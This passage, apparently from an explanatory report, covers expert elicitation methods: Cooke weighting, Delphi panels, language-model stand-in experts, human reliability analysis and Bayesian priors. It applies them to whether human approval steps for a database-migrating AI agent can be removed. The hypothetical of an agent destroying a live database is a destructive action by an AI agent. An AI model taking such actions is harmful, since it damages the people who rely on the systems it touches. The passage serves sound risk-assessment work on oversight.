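Earlier tests had mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two analyses by Lin and Cheng reached opposite conclusions. Cooke objects that such tests held out one question at a time, which is unfair to the weights. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. The objection is sound, although Cooke is defending his own method.

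Ten questions are also very few. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the critics Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. But the method may not need to detect differences that small. In the 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, and ten questions are enough to detect a gap that large.

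The questions should also be independent, because if all ten concern the same agent, one mistaken belief about it could cause errors in every answer. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions.

Correcting experts' estimates cannot establish that their skill at the calibration questions carries over to the question of interest. A database administrator who accurately predicts how many migrations developers will reverse next month has had plenty of feedback on migrations, but nobody at the company has had any on how often an agent destroys the live database.

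Testing experts is still worthwhile because most of them do badly. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 applications were statistically accurate. A team that asks only its most senior engineer for an estimate will probably get a range that is too narrow.

### Delphi panels and AI risk models

The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, relies on discussion instead of test scores. Experts give estimates and reasons separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months.

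Discussion can show experts that they are answering different questions, a problem that weighting can't fix. If one expert assumes that the agent has the live database's password and another assumes it doesn't, reading each other's reasons should reveal the difference. But discussion also draws people towards the group's average, whether or not it is right. Agreement in the last round is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the organiser should keep the first-round answers.

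SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has used a version of Delphi to estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, such as ransomware against small companies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. This calculation is close to the formula for marginal risk, though it concerns criminals using AI rather than accidents by agents.

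Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine models. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered again after a workshop. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI capability.

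The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% but a dollar figure has no upper limit. The same would probably happen with approval steps, where experts may roughly agree on a catch rate but differ enormously about the cost of a leak.

The experts also didn't reliably recognize when their estimates were unusual. An expert should give a wider range when their estimate is far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the starting figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure.

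Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also say their method handles extreme losses poorly, because people find it hard to picture rare catastrophes when estimating an average. They recommend modelling those losses separately. A team with an agent would then ask experts separately about the chance of a loss above $1 million, instead of hoping that they include it in an average loss of $500.

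### Language models as stand-in experts

Human experts are expensive, so Murray and colleagues used a language model instead for the other eight attack models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional backgrounds and treated the five sets of results as if they came from five experts. One human expert then looked for implausible values.

On the attack model that both Claude and the humans estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the team multiplied the estimates together, the humans' estimate of the added risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Nobody knows the true figure, so the humans' estimates could be too high rather than Claude's too low.

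Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on questions with known answers. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how AI agents would score on three security benchmarks, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. That error is small, but the panels could see other agents' scores on the same benchmark. A team estimating how often its agent will wreck a database has no comparable data to give a panel.

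The models were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model five backgrounds didn't produce five independent opinions. After discussion, panelists running on the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points, while panelists with the same background running on different models still differed by 4.4. A team that wants a second opinion from a language model should use a different model.

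Agreement with a human panel does not show that an estimate is accurate, because human panels also disagree with each other. Lorenz and Fritz also reran SaferAI's earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which had used two human panels. The two panels' estimates of the same probabilities differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's, so they were far from the other's.

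Language models are most useful here for checking how questions are worded. In a rerun of the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts misread one item, starting from the average ransom across all attacks instead of the average among victims who paid. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the item and ran it again. A team could test its questions on a model in the same way before taking up its human experts' time.

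Cooke's weights can also apply to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that calibration questions can identify unreliable models on a panel.

### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have long needed a figure similar to an approver's catch rate. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that an operator will fail at a specific task, such as noticing a leak in time. An analyst studies the task and then applies a set of rules to calculate the probability, so the result depends on both judgment and a formula.

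In SPAR-H, the analyst starts with a 1% chance of misdiagnosis and multiplies it to reflect eight conditions, including available time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the display. Suppose an approver has to judge a migration command that doesn't name its database. The analyst could reasonably call the task highly complex, which multiplies the chance of misdiagnosis by 5, to 5%, or decide that the display lacks essential information, which multiplies it by 50, to 50%.

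In the worked example without an automated reviewer, removing this approver would add $47,500 a month on the first reading and $25,000 on the second. The tenfold disagreement about misses less than doubles the marginal risk, because the approver catches 95% on the first reading and 50% on the second. It changes the residual risk with the approver in place tenfold, from $2,500 to $25,000 a month.

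Two large studies compared such predictions with what operators did. The first was NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which used a full-scale control-room simulator in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents, and 13 teams of analysts, who didn't know the crews' results, predicted how often crews would fail at each task. The staff who analysed the crews' performance didn't know the predictions.

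In one simulated accident, crews had to start emergency cooling when the water level in two of three steam generators fell below 12%. When the gauges worked, all ten crews with usable data did this in time. In a harder version, two of the three gauges gave false readings, so the display never showed the condition in the instructions. Seven of the ten crews started too late, and only one of the three that started in time had worked out that the gauges were wrong. Similarly, an approver who sees a migration command with no database name lacks information needed to judge it.

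Many analysts underestimated the failure rate for the hardest tasks. One team estimated a 2.5% chance of failure on a task that every crew failed. The team had assumed that operators already following a written procedure had nothing left to diagnose. A manager could make the same mistake by assuming that an approver with a checklist will catch whatever the checklist covers.

For a typical task in one set of accidents, the predictions differed by a factor of about 100, even after excluding the highest and lowest. In the other set, the factor was about 10. No method gave consistently high or low predictions, so an organisation couldn't ensure safety by choosing a "conservative" one. As a group, though, the predictions mostly ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty.

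Two teams used SPAR-H and disagreed in the way the migration example suggests. The US nuclear regulator's team counted the false gauges as complexity, while Idaho National Laboratory's team counted them as a problem with the display. Of the two, only the regulator's team was too optimistic about the hardest tasks.

Analysts were also sometimes too pessimistic. Most assumed that a crew that started cooling too late was more likely to fail at its next chance, and their estimates for that second failure were too high. All seven late crews recovered before the reactor core was damaged, possibly because they kept getting new information. Similarly, a developer who approves a bad migration may well notice when the website breaks. Someone estimating the value of a later check shouldn't assume that one mistake makes another more likely.

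The second study could better separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it, because two teams used each of the four main methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) compared the predictions of nine analyst teams with the performance of four crews at a US plant. The analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, but many again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest one, which all four crews failed.

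Estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less, with SPAR-H the least consistent method. Analysts had to make important choices themselves, such as how much time a step takes, which condition a difficulty belongs under and whether operators would correct their own errors. Studying the task more deeply helped analysts understand what could go wrong, but it didn't necessarily improve their estimates.

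Neither study provides much evidence about easy tasks. NRC calculated that if none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%. For approval steps, human reliability analysis is probably most useful for finding out why an approver would miss a problem, for example because the prompt omits the database name. The team can then fix the prompt and measure how often approvers catch planted actions.

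### An expert's estimate and a clean record

Once a team has some data, it can combine them with an expert's estimate instead of choosing between the two. The expert's starting estimate is called a prior. A convenient way to express it is as an imaginary track record. An expert who says "about 1 failure in 1,000 actions, but I'm not very sure" might treat the opinion as worth one failure in 1,000 past actions. The update is then simple:

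**expected failure rate = (prior failures + observed failures) ÷ (prior actions + observed actions)**

In statistical terms, this is the average of a beta distribution after an update on independent successes and failures.

A second, more pessimistic expert might start with an estimate of one failure in 100 actions. The table shows how much the two experts' estimates still differ after the agent completes a given number of actions without a failure. The dollar figures again assume 100,000 actions a month, a 60% catch rate, a $500 loss and no automated reviewer.

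| Clean actions | Optimist's failure rate | Pessimist's failure rate | Monthly risk added by removing the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1.00% | $30,000 or $300,000 |
| 59 | 0.094% | 0.63% | $28,000 or $189,000 |
| 598 | 0.063% | 0.14% | $19,000 or $43,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.025% | 0.032% | $7,500 or $9,700 |

After 59 clean actions, the risk estimate still depends mostly on which expert the team asked. After 598, the experts still disagree, but both would keep the approval step because they put the risk above the cost of the human's time, about $8,300 a month. After 2,995, they nearly agree, but their estimates fall on either side of that cost, so the optimist would remove the step and the pessimist would keep it. Experts don't have to agree if all of their estimates fall on the same side of the cost.

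An expert's confidence matters as much as their best guess. If the optimist were much surer, with an opinion that carried as much weight as observing 10 failures in 10,000 actions, 598 actions without a failure would lower the estimate only from $30,000 to $28,000. An overconfident expert's prior can therefore outweigh a lot of real evidence, which is a good reason to test experts with calibration questions first.

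The record also has to show what would have happened without an approver. If failures are recorded only when the approver refuses an action, and the approver catches 60% of harmful actions, 598 clean approvals provide about as much evidence as 359 clean actions. The two estimates are then $22,000 and $65,000.

For rare disasters, an expert's prior estimate matters for much longer. Suppose one expert initially estimates one disaster in a million actions, another estimates one in 100,000, and each disaster costs $1 million. After a month of 100,000 actions without a disaster, removing an approver who catches 60% of disasters would add about $55,000 a month in expected losses by the first expert's updated estimate and $300,000 by the second's.

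A team can't avoid this by using a standard "non-informative" prior. The nuclear study used one called the Jeffreys prior, which is equivalent to having already seen half a failure in one action. It is a sensible default for tasks that operators often fail, but it is pessimistic for a disaster this rare. After the same clean month, it gives almost exactly the pessimist's $300,000.

### When to rely on judgment

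The best argument for expert judgment is that a team can't avoid it. A team that removes an approval step without estimating the added risk is still assuming that the risk is acceptable, and nobody can check that assumption unless it is written down. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets other experts identify exactly where they disagree. Even wrong numbers can serve this purpose, provided people treat them as open to correction.

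Experts may also know things that no general test can show. A company's database administrator knows which configuration files contain live passwords and whether anyone has practised restoring the backup. Expert judgment is strongest on questions like these, where the expert has had repeated feedback. Experts are also fairly good at ranking, so a team can reasonably ask them which approvals to keep first.

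Expert judgment is hardest to trust on the frequency of disasters that have never happened and on new models whose mistakes nobody has seen, because experts have had no feedback on either. Multiplying several of their guesses can produce a figure that looks precise but is wrong by a factor of a hundred. In the simulator studies, analysts were too optimistic about the tasks that operators found hardest. Experts may similarly overestimate an approver's chance of noticing a problem that the approval prompt doesn't show.

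The choice of experts can also bias the estimate. A manager who wants to remove approvals can pick three confident engineers who think the agent is safe, and averaging their answers won't reveal the bias. Calibration questions offer some protection, as does including someone who would have to clean up after an accident.

A team can also score its experts' predictions so that their judgment is easier to assess next time. Before each quarter, each expert could predict how many migrations developers will reverse, how many planted commands approvers will miss, and how long a test restore will take. Within a year, the team would have a dozen scored predictions from each expert, with very little effort.
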